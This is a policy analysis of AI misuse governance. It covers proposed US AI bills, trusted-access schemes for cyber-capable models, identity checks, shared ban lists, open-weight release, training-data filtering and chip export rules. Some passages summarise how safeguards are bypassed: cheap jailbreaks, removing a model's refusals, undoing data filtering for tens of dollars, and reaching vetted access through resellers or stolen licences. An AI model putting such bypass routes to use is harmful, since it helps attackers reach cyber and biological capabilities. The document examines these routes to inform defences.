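Congress has not passed a federal AI law, but several bills are circulating. The main one in the House of Representatives is the FRONTIER Act, from Democrat Lori Trahan and Republican Jay Obernolte. Their June draft would have blocked state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Senate negotiators have been working on a draft that would create a duty of care for AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and also override state laws, as Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

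In October, Politico published a rival bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers. Developers would have to test their models, publish safety plans and submit to regular reviews by evaluators registered with the Commerce Department. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the government could intervene only if a model threatened foreseeable and imminent harm through a cyberattack, a biological weapon or an escape from its developer's control. The harm would have to exceed $1 billion in damage or leave more than 50 people dead or badly hurt. The Commerce Department would also have to persuade a federal judge in Washington, and no other agency could halt the model.

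This is an emergency measure, and it would do little to strengthen the weakest safeguards. No incident the leading companies have disclosed has caused harm on that scale, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). A judge might well decide that a $58 jailbreak is not enough reason to halt a model, particularly if the developer could show that attackers had other models to choose from.

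Critics think the draft would leave the public worse off. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the draft could make stopping a dangerous model legally harder than it is now. Under such a law, the officials who wanted Fable 5 offline in June would have had to convince a judge that a catastrophe was imminent. They would probably have lost, based on what is public about Amazon's jailbreak.

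thezvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* quotes Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, who finds Anthropic's draft weaker than the FRONTIER Act, mainly in its emergency powers and in the power to write detailed rules. But he concedes that these are also the powers a president could most easily abuse against a company he dislikes. Anthropic would presumably see the weaker powers as an advantage, having been such a target itself.

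For jailbreaks, the power to write rules matters more than the power to shut a model down. An agency that could write rules could set a minimum test, add new attacks every few months and phase in penalties, all without going back to Congress. Rules would also leave less room for favouritism, since every company would face the same test and know it in advance. Bullock describes this rule-writing power as very strong in the FRONTIER Act and almost absent from Anthropic's draft.

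He does prefer the auditing provisions in Anthropic's draft, which would give auditors a continuing role and better access to information. Developers could pay the auditors, as long as the fee didn't depend on the result. That removes the most direct conflict of interest, but an auditor who wants to be rehired still has a reason to be lenient. A regulator could address this by choosing the auditor and billing the developer.

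The most bitter dispute is over state laws. Anthropic's draft would override state and local rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill*. Technology groups say that differing state rules are too expensive to follow. A single national rule would also have the advantage of binding all the American competitors at once. Thezvi objects that the country would give up important state laws for some transparency and little enforcement. Anthropic has since said it will rewrite the wording on state laws. Rather than override state laws, Congress could set a national minimum and let states demand more, though companies would then still face several sets of rules.

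### Would small companies bear the burden?

Testing, audits and reports cost small and large companies about the same, so common rules could entrench the largest developers. To avoid this, such rules usually exempt smaller developers. According to Baker Botts, the framework behind Anthropic's bill covers only developers of very large models that have more than $500 million in yearly AI revenue or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act also put their main duties on companies with over $500 million in revenue.

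However, a developer's revenue doesn't matter to an attacker. In the earlier formula, a safeguard prevents a share 1 − *s* × *r* of the added harm. Suppose that every large company has perfect safeguards, that a small one has none, and that every blocked attacker switches to the small company's model. Exempting the small company then removes a fifth of the safeguards' benefit if its model gives a fifth of the uplift that the others give, and all of the benefit if its model is as good as theirs. Exemptions make sense for companies with weaker models, but revenue is only a rough guide to which companies have them.

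It would be better to base the duty on what a model can do and make it cheaper to comply with. A small developer could license a filter from a larger one, or sell its model through a host that already runs one. A government institute could run the jailbreak test for free. Even a fairly thorough automated test like FAR.AI's costs little compared with training a leading model, though fixing the problems it finds may cost much more than the test.

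### May competitors agree on safeguards?

When the Accord's six signers meet to set standards, they will be competitors discussing how to restrict their own products. American antitrust law forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and EU law has a similar ban. Good intentions aren't a complete defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an association had barred its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court held that competitors can't justify such an agreement by claiming that competition itself is dangerous. AI companies that agreed to slow down because competition makes them careless would be making a similar claim.

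White House approval might not protect them either. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co.* (1940), oil companies that had propped up prices pointed out that officials had known about the scheme and gone along with it. The Supreme Court ruled that informal approval gave them no immunity.

Courts are much more tolerant of technical standards than of agreements on prices. They generally weigh a standard's benefits against the damage to competition, and consider how the competitors arrived at it. In *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel electrical conduit packed a fire-safety association's meeting with new members who voted to keep plastic conduit out of its code. The Supreme Court refused to give the company behind the plan immunity from an antitrust suit.

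An AI standard would carry less antitrust risk if outsiders helped write it, if it used published tests, and if each company could choose how to pass. Requiring models to resist common jailbreaks restricts competition far less than requiring every company to buy the same filter, let alone agreeing to delay new models. Companies can also avoid an agreement. Each can decide independently to meet FAR.AI's standard, and American antitrust law generally allows them to lobby together for a law. If Congress or a regulator then imposed the test, the companies would no longer need an agreement, so competition law is a reason to prefer a public rule to a private deal.

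### Developers beyond the law's reach

None of the Chinese developers in the earlier tests signed the Accord or the Paris Call, but some laws can still apply to them. The EU's AI Act covers any developer that puts a model on the European market, wherever it is based, so a Chinese company that sells hosted access in Europe must comply or risk losing those customers. Fines do little to deter a developer with no business there, and neither fines nor bans can recall weights that people have already downloaded.

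This weakens the case for a common rule but doesn't eliminate it. In the game, suppose that a foreign company sells an equally capable model with no safeguards. The shared benefit of 6 then disappears even if A and B both comply. A fine would have to be more than 4, instead of more than 1, to keep them complying, and it would provide very little protection for now.

But foreign and open-weight models have usually been months behind. If every American developer had met the Minimal Standard in July 2026, attackers who wanted the most serious browser exploits would have struggled to find a substitute, because that month's best open-weight model built none in testing. Gemini and Grok were on sale throughout, and the open-weight GLM-5.3 arrived in August. A common rule would have protected people from those exploits for a matter of weeks, and for longer from any attacks that the newest closed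 models could carry out but GLM-5.3 couldn't.

The months before open-weight models match a new ability are more useful if the rule already exists when that ability appears. A test that takes a year to negotiate will be finished after those models are released, which is another reason to let a regulator update it. China's participation would help more than any refinement of the test, because several of the strongest open-weight models come from Chinese companies.

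## Can control over who gets access work across companies?

A common test can show whether a model refuses dangerous requests, but some of those requests come from defenders who need the answers. Companies can try to tell defenders from attackers by checking who their users are. By the end of 2026, such checks kept most people away from the strongest hacking models at both OpenAI and Anthropic. When one company banned someone, the checks did much less to stop that person from opening an ordinary account at another, because no general rule requires companies to compare their customers.

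### How trusted access works

Trusted access gives vetted users a more capable or less restricted model than the public gets. In April 2026, Anthropic's Project Glasswing opened Claude Mythos Preview to roughly 50 selected organisations. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more in June, each of which had to meet Anthropic's security requirements.

OpenAI also accepts individuals into Trusted Access for Cyber, which it launched in February and was expanding in April to thousands of people and hundreds of teams, according to its *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) describes a shift at OpenAI from restricting what models can do towards verifying who uses them. The scheme is now part of a product line called Daybreak and has two tiers, Blue and Red.

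| Level of access | Who can get it | What it unlocks |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Any customer | Public models with their normal safeguards |
| Daybreak Blue | Approved adults, organisations and governments | Fewer refusals on some models, such as GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Sol |
| Daybreak Red | Approved businesses | Fewer refusals on the newest public models, including GPT-6.2 Astra, and access to GPT-5.6 Cyber |
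| Red with separate approval | A small group of Red customers | GPT-6 Cyber |

An organisation that applies may have to describe its security work and name the account it will use. OpenAI then weighs the applicant's identity, the risk, the intended use and how much the applicant could help cybersecurity more widely. Buying a contract doesn't guarantee approval. Individuals must pass a government ID check. According to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*, since September 1 they have also had to log in with a passkey stored on a physical device, which makes their accounts harder to steal.

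Even after approval, an administrator has to turn on reduced refusals for particular people or projects, and they stay off until someone enables them for a request. GPT-6 Cyber also accepts API requests only from network addresses on an approved list, so someone who steals a customer's API key can't simply use it from their own computer, as the criminals in the earlier threat reports did.

OpenAI continues to monitor customers after approving them. GPT-6 Cyber checks in with the company more often when a request involves high-risk behaviour, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*. OpenAI's normal storage of conversations also still applies to approved customers, so investigators can usually review those conversations.

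A company that suspects a customer can withdraw trusted access without banning them. Individuals who don't set up the passkey, for example, go back to the standard models but can still use ChatGPT. Governments can also end access, as happened in June when Anthropic's partners lost Mythos 5 for two weeks.

### What have the vetted users achieved?

The schemes have found many real flaws, but software makers have been slow to fix them. Anthropic used Mythos Preview to scan open-source software, and the model flagged 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Reviewers, mostly from independent security firms, checked 1,752 of those 6,202. Anthropic reports that 1,587 were real and 1,094 were as serious as the model had estimated. At that rate, the 6,202 would include nearly 3,900 serious flaws.

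In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier objects that almost none of the flaws had been fixed and that Anthropic wouldn't release the details.

OpenAI and the security firm Trail of Bits founded Patch the Planet, whose public dashboard listed 1,995 findings in 68 open-source projects on October 25, according to Exame's *OpenAI acelera busca por falhas, mas correções viram gargalo da defesa* (2026). The team had written 679 fixes, and the projects had accepted 466, or 23% of the findings. Trail of Bits also found that more than 130 changes already adopted by projects had introduced 21 new faults, though none of them broke a security protection.

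The best evidence of a direct benefit comes from Poland, where the national cyber agency, CERT Polska, used OpenAI's models to help find six flaws in software for MikroTik's network routers. MikroTik fixed them, and CERT Polska confirmed that the fixes stopped attacks it had already seen, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI*. OpenAI is describing its own customers, but the agency could easily contradict its account.

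These figures don't measure how much the vetting added, because nobody has compared the results with what the same people could have found using ordinary public models. Lack of access may also not be most defenders' main problem. *Advancing America’s Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*, from the policy research group IAPS, argues that defenders must build the models into their daily work and that many critical organisations lack the expertise to do so.

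### Does vetting keep attackers out?

Access through Glasswing has probably leaked at least once. Just Security cites reports that a group of unauthorised users reached Mythos and other Anthropic models. The risk of a leak grows with the number of partners. If each organisation had a 1% chance of leaking access in a year (an invented figure), 50 organisations would have about a 40% chance of at least one leak, and 200 would have about an 87% chance. The company can cut off leaked access once it notices, which it couldn't do if someone had stolen the weights.

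OpenAI's lower tier is easier to enter. Max Justicz, a robotics executive who looks for security flaws as a hobby, told TechCrunch that he joined Daybreak Blue by uploading a photo of his driver's licence. He then asked GPT-5.6 Sol to search code where he had once found a flaw. In two hours, it found a severe flaw that could let attackers take over servers running Ubuntu, a popular version of Linux. Justicz reported the flaw and the maintainers fixed it, but someone who joined with a stolen licence might have kept the flaw secret.

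OpenAI tells applicants on its application page, *Request Daybreak Access*, that it doesn't expect these checks to prevent all misuse. It seems to manage the risk by limiting what Blue users get. They have no extra freedom with GPT-6.2 Astra, and Justicz thinks OpenAI recently made Blue worse at finding flaws.

The checks are strictest where a mistake would do the most damage. NDTV's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber With 'Critical' Cybersecurity Rating* reports that OpenAI's researchers used the model to help build working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, 588 of them previously unknown. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026) reports that OpenAI limited the first release because the model could greatly strengthen attacks in the wrong hands.

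If OpenAI refuses a stranger access to GPT-6 Cyber, he will have just as much trouble getting an unrestricted Mythos from Anthropic, because both companies restrict the same ability. This is the clearest case of access control working across companies, and it doesn't require them to exchange any information. If a third company sold an equally capable model to everyone, the vetting at the other two would protect very little.

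Open-weight models limit the benefit in the same way. Drew Dennison, whose company Semgrep belongs to both schemes, told SC Media that restricting the best models "doesn't touch what's already sitting on a GPU somewhere". *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding and colleagues, 2026) goes further, arguing that access controls fail once capable models are widely available. That is true of abilities that have already spread, but it doesn't justify releasing the newest ones early. When Dennison spoke, he thought no open-weight model was close to Mythos at building exploits, but GLM-5.3 narrowed that gap soon afterwards.

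### Who decides whom to trust?

The companies decide who gets access, and they have favoured organisations they already know. R Street Institute's *AI Makes the Cybersecurity Game Faster, Not New* criticises Glasswing for giving early access mainly to large, well-known companies. Independent researchers can't apply for Daybreak Red. Researchers who do get access may struggle to pay for it, since Justicz spent about $5,000 on subscriptions and usage to find several exploits.

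To widen access, OpenAI promised $1 billion in subsidised use over six months for essential services and organisations with few resources. It also lets approved security vendors use its models in products for their customers, which the ordinary Daybreak rules forbid. Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026) reports that approved organisations had previously used the models mostly on systems they owned or had permission to test.

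A small hospital can therefore benefit without applying for access itself. But the vendor now decides whom to serve, and OpenAI probably knows less about that hospital than about a direct customer. A careless vendor could become the easiest way for attackers to get access.

Just Security argues that governments shouldn't have to depend on a company's goodwill for decisions this important. CyberScoop adds that a company's interest in limiting its liability and embarrassment isn't the same as protecting the public. These are good arguments for outside oversight, but it's less clear that officials should pick the users. In June, the government chose which partners got Mythos 5 back first, and outsiders couldn't easily check its reasons.

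Published criteria and a right of appeal would help whoever decides who gets access. A professional body could also vet researchers once on behalf of all companies, so independent researchers wouldn't have to fill in the same forms several times. But an impostor who fooled that body would gain access at every company.

### Would identity checks for everyone help?

AI companies have begun to copy parts of "know your customer", the duty of banks to establish who their clients are. In April 2025 OpenAI announced identity checks for organisations that wanted to use its latest models in their software. Forrester expected the checks to involve a photo ID from a permitted country and proof that the developer belonged to the organisation (*OpenAI Requires Identity Verification For Access To Its Latest Models*). The analyst Avivah Litan pointed out in IT Brew's *OpenAI's API verification for orgs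 a first step, say analysts* (2025) that the checks verify the organisation and not each user.

An identity check mainly makes a ban last, which matters most for people who keep returning to the same company, like the man in Bangladesh with 29 Claude accounts. It can't detect someone who means harm but has done nothing yet, and it doesn't stop a banned person from signing up with another company using his real passport, unless the two companies compare records.

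The experience of banks suggests that access controls across AI companies would have only modest results. Banks have to identify customers, monitor their transactions and report suspicious ones, yet the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that authorities seize less than 1% of the criminal money that passes through the financial system. This figure understates the benefit of the checks because it leaves out the criminals they deter, but it shows that a great deal of criminal money still gets through.

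An experiment with shell companies is closer to the problem of switching. International rules require the firms that set up companies to identify their customers, much as banks must. For *Global Shell Games* (2012), Findley, Nielson and Sharman posed as consultants and emailed more than 3,700 of these firms in 182 countries. Of the replies, 48% didn't ask for proper identification, including 22% that didn't ask for any. If each reply has a 22% chance of coming from a firm that asks for no identification, a customer who gets five replies has a 71% chance of finding at least one such firm, so someone refused by a careful firm could often get around the refusal by sending a few more emails.

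Criminals can also get past a check that works as intended. Money launderers pay other people, known as mules, for the use of their real bank accounts, and AI users can pay for the use of someone else's account too. Resellers are a bigger problem, because the AI company checks the reseller but never sees its customers. The platform that sent chikungunya requests to Claude served dozens of scientists this way. OpenAI bans reselling Daybreak access, but it has to notice unusual patterns of use to enforce the ban.

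Strict checks also burden honest people. Banks that feared fines closed the accounts of charities and money-transfer businesses because that was cheaper than investigating them. An AI company under similar pressure might turn away biologists from poor countries, or anyone whose documents its software can't read. Many people also tell chatbots about their health or their marriages, and may not want those conversations linked to their passports. Willison (2026) notes in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* that OpenAI has used an outside company, Persona, to process ID photos. Customers may therefore have to trust two companies with their data.

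Companies can avoid most of these drawbacks by asking for identification only from people who want access to a model's dangerous abilities, as OpenAI does with Daybreak. Most users would never need to show a document, but neither would an attacker who needs only ordinary abilities.

### What could companies tell each other?

Leading developers already have a voluntary agreement to share information, which every member of the Frontier Model Forum signed in March 2025. Meserole (2026), the Forum's director, lists the six members as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The agreement covers weaknesses such as jailbreaks, threats such as suspected attackers and their methods, and worrying new AI abilities in areas like hacking and biological weapons.

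A year later, the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had exchanged collections of jailbreaks, details of security flaws and improved safety procedures. They had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for requests that could serve good or harmful purposes. The Forum gives no figures for how many jailbreaks members shared, how quickly they shared them, or how many recipients then blocked. It plans to try sharing with other leading AI companies.

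Companies can help directly by sharing new jailbreaks with each other. If a jailbreak works on several models and every company blocks it the same day, an attacker who loses it at one company can't use it at another. This requires companies to act quickly on what they receive. Google belongs to the Forum, yet FAR.AI jailbroke Gemini 3.1 Pro with mostly public building blocks. Google could have learned about those without a confidential warning, so a lack of information probably wasn't its main problem. Grok's developer isn't a member of the Forum.

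Warnings about an attack in progress could include network addresses, stolen payment cards or an unusual pattern of requests. Companies already exchange some tips, such as the one from OpenAI that led Anthropic to the political posts in Kenya. TechInformed's *OpenAI expands cyber AI access for vetted defenders* reports that in April 2026 OpenAI proposed a faster system, a hub where AI and cloud companies could share information about threats in real time and respond together.

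Competitors can evidently cooperate when their own business is at stake. *Frontier Model Forum*, a blog post that relays Bloomberg's reporting, describes OpenAI, Anthropic and Google using the Forum in April 2026 to share signs that Chinese companies were copying their models. AI companies could use the same channels to warn each other about people who seek help with weapons.

A shared list of banned users would affect switching most directly. Suppose that a company bans an attacker, and that five others sell equally good models. Four of those use the list and can recognise him. He tries companies at random and gives up after two more refusals. His next attempt would have succeeded without the list, but now he has a 40% chance of reaching the one company that doesn't use it. In the earlier formula, *s* falls from 1 to 0.4, and the ban prevents 60% of the harm instead of none. If he knows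 which company doesn't use the list, however, he will go there first and the list won't prevent any harm.

Recognising the same person at another company is difficult too. Email addresses are easy to replace, and a passport number helps only if both companies ask for one. Companies could compare scrambled versions of these numbers without sharing the originals, but a stolen passport would still prevent a match.

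The main risk of a shared list is that other companies would repeat one company's mistake. A researcher whom Anthropic bans by mistake can still use ChatGPT today. With an automatic shared list, she might lose access to every leading model at once and not know whom to ask for a correction. Anthropic didn't claim that the scientists in the chikungunya case meant any harm, so it would have been unfair to pass on their names as dangerous. It would make more sense to share only serious, well-documented cases and have each company review them before acting.

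### What does the law allow?

Technical information is the easiest to share. A description of a jailbreak needn't identify anybody, and in 2014 the US Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission said that antitrust law shouldn't prevent legitimate sharing of information about cyber threats. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 gave companies antitrust and liability protection for this sharing and required them to remove personal details unrelated to the threat. Congress let the law lapse for several weeks in late 2025, so its protection isn't dependable.

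Personal data is harder to share. European privacy law lets companies use such data to prevent fraud if they need it and the person's interests don't outweigh theirs. It is stricter about data on criminal offences, which might include a note that someone tried to build a weapon. Competition law also becomes a bigger problem if companies agree to refuse everyone on the list, because that resembles a boycott. The risk is lower if each company decides for itself how to respond to a warning.

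Banks have a clearer legal route. Section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act protects American banks from lawsuits when they tell each other about customers they suspect of laundering money or financing terrorism. The banks must register first and keep the information secure. Congress could write a similar rule for AI companies, limited to the most serious kinds of misuse, and add a way for people to correct errors.

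### Could governments make hosts check their users?

Controls over who gets access don't work if another host asks only for payment. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026) reports a warning from Microsoft and Nvidia that, for open-weight models, the original provider's safeguards "are no longer universally enforceable" once other organisations hold the weights. The host is then the only company that can check the customer.

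OpenAI's October 2026 blueprint, *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, asks governments to require developers, hosts like these, companies that build on the models, and users to secure the systems they control. That would help against stolen accounts and break-ins. But a host with secure computers could still sell access to anyone, so lawmakers would also have to require hosts to know who their customers are.

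A partial precedent is the US Commerce Department's January 2024 proposal to make American cloud companies verify the identities of their foreign customers and report some who trained large AI models. The Biden administration left office without finalising the rule. It was aimed mainly at people who rent computers, but people who attempt jailbreaks usually just send requests to a model.

A duty for hosts could be much narrower than the one for banks. It could apply only to models whose dangerous abilities exceed a certain level, and require the host to identify customers who want reduced safeguards, keep records for a limited time and act on credible warnings. Resellers would need the same duty, or customers could avoid the check by buying through one. A small host might find this expensive, but it could pay a shared service to do the checks.

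Such a rule would make it harder to switch between hosts in the countries that adopted it. Someone refused at one host would face similar checks at the next, and would have to use a false identity or find a host outside those countries. The rule would not affect attackers who run a downloaded model themselves.

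## What can be done once anyone can download a capable model?

When an attacker runs a model on his own computer, no host can refuse, monitor or ban him. Before release, developers can still choose what a model learns and whether to publish it, and governments can try to slow the companies that train such models. Once the weights are public, protection has to come from elsewhere, such as a company that refuses to make dangerous DNA or a software maker that fixes a flaw before anyone exploits it. These defences work whichever model the attacker uses. But they have gaps too, because an attacker can look for a DNA supplier with weak screening, much as he can look for a chatbot with weak safeguards.

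### Testing the version attackers will use

A developer that tests a model only with its refusals in place doesn't learn how it will behave for attackers, who will remove them. Dombrowski and colleagues estimate the danger by multiplying a model's score on a test of dangerous knowledge by the share of dangerous requests it answers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gets 70% of the test questions right. If it answers 5% of dangerous requests, the estimate is 3.5%. If somebody removes its refusals and it then answers 95%, the estimate is 66.5%. The researchers call the difference between these two estimates the safety gap, and it grew with the size of the models they tested. Testing only the intact version is therefore most misleading for the most capable models.

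The estimate is crude, because a model can get a quarter of a four-option test right by guessing. But most developers offered less. In July 2025 Dombrowski and colleagues found no sign that Meta, Alibaba or DeepSeek had published results for versions of their models that don't refuse requests. OpenAI published such results for gpt-oss a month later.

A developer must also decide what to compare the results with. In November 2026 the American company Reflection AI released Beam, its first open-weight model. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the company wanted to add no risk "beyond what is already in the ecosystem", so it compared Beam with 12 other open-weight models.

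| Biology test | Beam's score | Beam's rank among the 13 | Reference score for human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| General molecular biology | 48.5% | 8th | 33% |
| Advanced research problems | 37.9% | 8th | 14% |
| Laboratory methods in virology | 52% | Joint 3rd | 21.1% |
| Laboratory work with dangerous human pathogens | 61% | 1st | 31% |

Beam's first place in the last test means little, because only one percentage point separated the top five models. Reflection AI can fairly say that Beam adds little to what people could already download. But all 13 models beat the human experts on that test, so the same scores would look far more worrying if compared with a world without AI. Beam, like gpt-oss before it, is now part of the baseline against which the next model will be compared.

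These are written questions, so a good score doesn't show that a model could guide a novice through real laboratory work. But Reflection AI ran each model with its recommended settings, and someone who retrained a copy on biology might get more out of it.

### Releasing a model in stages

A developer can open a model in stages instead of keeping it closed for good or publishing it on the first day. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) proposes that developers open a model further only when they have credible evidence that they can manage the risks. A developer could sell hosted access first, then let vetted researchers examine the weights, and publish them last. If testers found something alarming during the first two stages, the developer could still withdraw the model.

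If every leading open-weight developer waited three months between offering hosted access and publishing a model, the capability lag for downloadable models would grow by three months. If one of them waited less, the lag would grow only by that shorter wait. Özcan and colleagues complain that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. Attackers could also use the hosted version during the wait, so the delay helps only if the host has decent safeguards.

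A common waiting period would also need Chinese developers to take part. The American and Chinese presidents discussed AI in November 2026 but announced no shared rule on publishing model weights.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Filtering the training data is meant to keep a model from learning what refusal training would only hide. The best-known test is *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at EleutherAI, a non-profit laboratory, and the UK AI Security Institute. The researchers trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens of text (a token is a word or part of one).

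The researchers compiled a list of terms common in papers on dangerous biology. Their strictest filter removed every document containing at least two of those terms, about 8% of the main training documents and 9% of those in the final stage. A less strict version used a small AI classifier to review the flagged documents from the final stage and restore the harmless ones. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

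The researchers then asked questions that are harmless in themselves but test knowledge close to what a bioweapons project would require. The filtered models did no better than chance when they couldn't compare the answer options. Their scores in unrelated subjects didn't noticeably fall.

Next, the team tried to restore the knowledge by retraining the models on the kind of text the filter had removed. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of this retraining, on about 300 million tokens, which was more than ten times as much as models whose knowledge had been suppressed after training. Retraining on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid the main alternative method but didn't restore the filtered models' knowledge.

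Filtered models could still answer questions well when the researchers included a passage containing the dangerous information. Combining filtering with the rival method prevented this, unless the researchers also retrained the model. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the right passage may not need the model much. That applies more to someone who needs a single fact than to a novice on a long project, where a model could connect hundreds of passages the novice wouldn't understand.

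Undoing the filter takes little computing power. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that one of O'Brien's retraining runs would cost about $50 if the attacker already had suitable data. O'Brien and colleagues expect the data to be the hard part. The collection they used, along with its tests, cost more than $200,000 to make. That expense would stop most novices, but not a well-funded group. If someone shared a retrained copy, others could use it without repeating the work.

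### Has filtering improved since?

Three studies from 2026 suggest that filtering works better on larger models, but that people can still undo it with few resources. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, because they couldn't afford to train models large enough to have dangerous abilities. Removing individual tokens from the training data made their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, as weak at medicine as an unfiltered model trained with a 7,000th of the computing power. Removing whole documents only made it as weak as one trained with about a 30th of the computing power. The effect of filtering grew with model size, which is encouraging, since Beam is more than 250 times larger than anything they trained.

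Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, went further and trained models to be bad at medicine. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they added one that made the model worse at predicting some of the medical documents they had filtered out. A model with about a billion parameters trained this way needed 2.09 million tokens of medical text to recover, compared with 0.1 million after filtering alone. That is about a twentyfold improvement, but it is still only about as much text as 20 novels. These figures can't be compared directly with O'Brien's 300 million because the two teams used different models and definitions of recovery.

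Maiwald and colleagues studied specialised models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) had warned that nobody had fully tested whether the effects of filtering such models' training data would survive retraining. When Maiwald and colleagues removed viral proteins from the training data, the models became worse at predictions about viruses and stayed about as good at everything else. But someone with the right data could undo this for at most about $80, even in the largest model.

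Filtering also deprives honest users of useful knowledge. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) explains that dangerous and useful biology are hard to separate because they share vocabulary, concepts and causes. It proposes marking the dangerous sentences during training instead, so that the model can learn which questions to refuse. This leaves the knowledge in the weights, so it probably suits hosted models better than downloadable ones. Maiwald and colleagues describe how a developer could confine the dangerous knowledge to a small part of the model and delete that part before release. Vetted scientists could still use the complete version through a trusted access scheme.

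*The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) raises a further, political objection, warning that a filter built to remove dangerous knowledge could just as easily remove historical events or unwelcome opinions. Developers who keep their filters secret make this harder to detect. O'Brien and colleagues found that companies that mentioned filtering didn't say precisely what they had removed or how they had checked the result. A developer could publish the categories it removed without publishing the documents.

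### Why biology is easier to filter than hacking

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering training data works for precise facts, which appear in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness. Much of what a novice needs for a biological weapon consists of such facts, while hacking relies more on general skill. Zhuo and colleagues argue that many attacks come from reasoning about how a system works and writing code to test it, so a model can devise one without having read an example. A developer could remove that ability only by making the model worse at programming, which many customers pay for.

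A model used for hacking can also learn from its mistakes within seconds, because the target computer responds to every attempt. A novice in a laboratory may wait days to find out that a step has failed, and then not know why.

In the earlier formula, filtering lowers *r* for biology, even if the open-weight model is only months behind in everything else. But a single capable model without the filter would raise *r* again. For Beam, Reflection AI filtered out duplicates, personal data and sexual content, but left filtering for particular dangers until later models. The 13 models in Reflection AI's comparison are already public, so filtering can now withhold only knowledge that those models lack.

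### Limiting access to chips

Governments can try to delay the next open-weight model by restricting the chips that developers train on. American rules already stopped companies with headquarters in China from buying the most advanced chips, but those companies could apparently still rent them in data centres in countries such as Malaysia (National Law Review, *BIS Buys a New Toaster*, 2026). In November 2026, the US Commerce Department issued a rule that its export control bureau says is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions (BIS, 2026).

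Since November 19, a supplier has needed a licence if it knows that a data centre anywhere in the world will give such a company more than a set amount of computing power. The limit equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) adds that a data centre may also need permission to use its existing chips for this purpose. Suppliers must keep records of how the data centre checks its customers, including their ownership.

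That is a tight limit for a leading developer. Reflection AI used about 10,500 chips of a newer type for four weeks in one stage of Beam's training. With 750 of those chips, that stage would have taken more than a year. But Chinese developers also have other chips, including some made in China.

*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) cites unnamed sources who say that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses these rented chips entirely. Suppose each of its models is four months behind when it comes out. With a release every six months, the lag grows to ten months before the next one and averages seven. With a release every year, it grows to 16 months and averages ten. The real effect could be smaller, because other developers release models in between, or larger, if Moonshot's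 models are also further behind at release.

The rule may not hold up in court. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the bureau used to say its rules didn't cover selling computing power, and had supported a bill to expand its authority. Smuggling is another weakness. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips within eight months. The new rule also requires licences for chips going to five countries with a high risk of diversion, including Malaysia and Singapore, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

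Even if the rule works, it won't hinder an attacker who needs only a few chips to run a model he has already downloaded. The rule also applies according to where a developer is headquartered, regardless of whether it publishes its weights, so an American company can still train a model on thousands of chips and release the weights for anyone to download.

### Making copying harder

A developer with too few chips has more reason to train on a rival model's answers, which save it some of the work of creating its own training data. In February 2026, Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

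To prevent rivals from copying its model's answers, a company can look for groups of accounts that send huge numbers of similar requests, close those accounts, and warn other companies. It's hard to tell a single copied answer from ordinary use, because a programmer and a rival may ask for the same code. But a rival needs a great many answers, while an attacker may need only a hundred, so volume limits and stricter identity checks should hinder copying more than they hinder misuse.

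If these measures worked, open-weight developers would have to produce more of their own training data, and the lag would grow. It isn't clear by how much, because outsiders can't tell how much of a model's ability came from copying. GLM-5.3's skill at building exploits suggests that a developer can gain some abilities without copying them.

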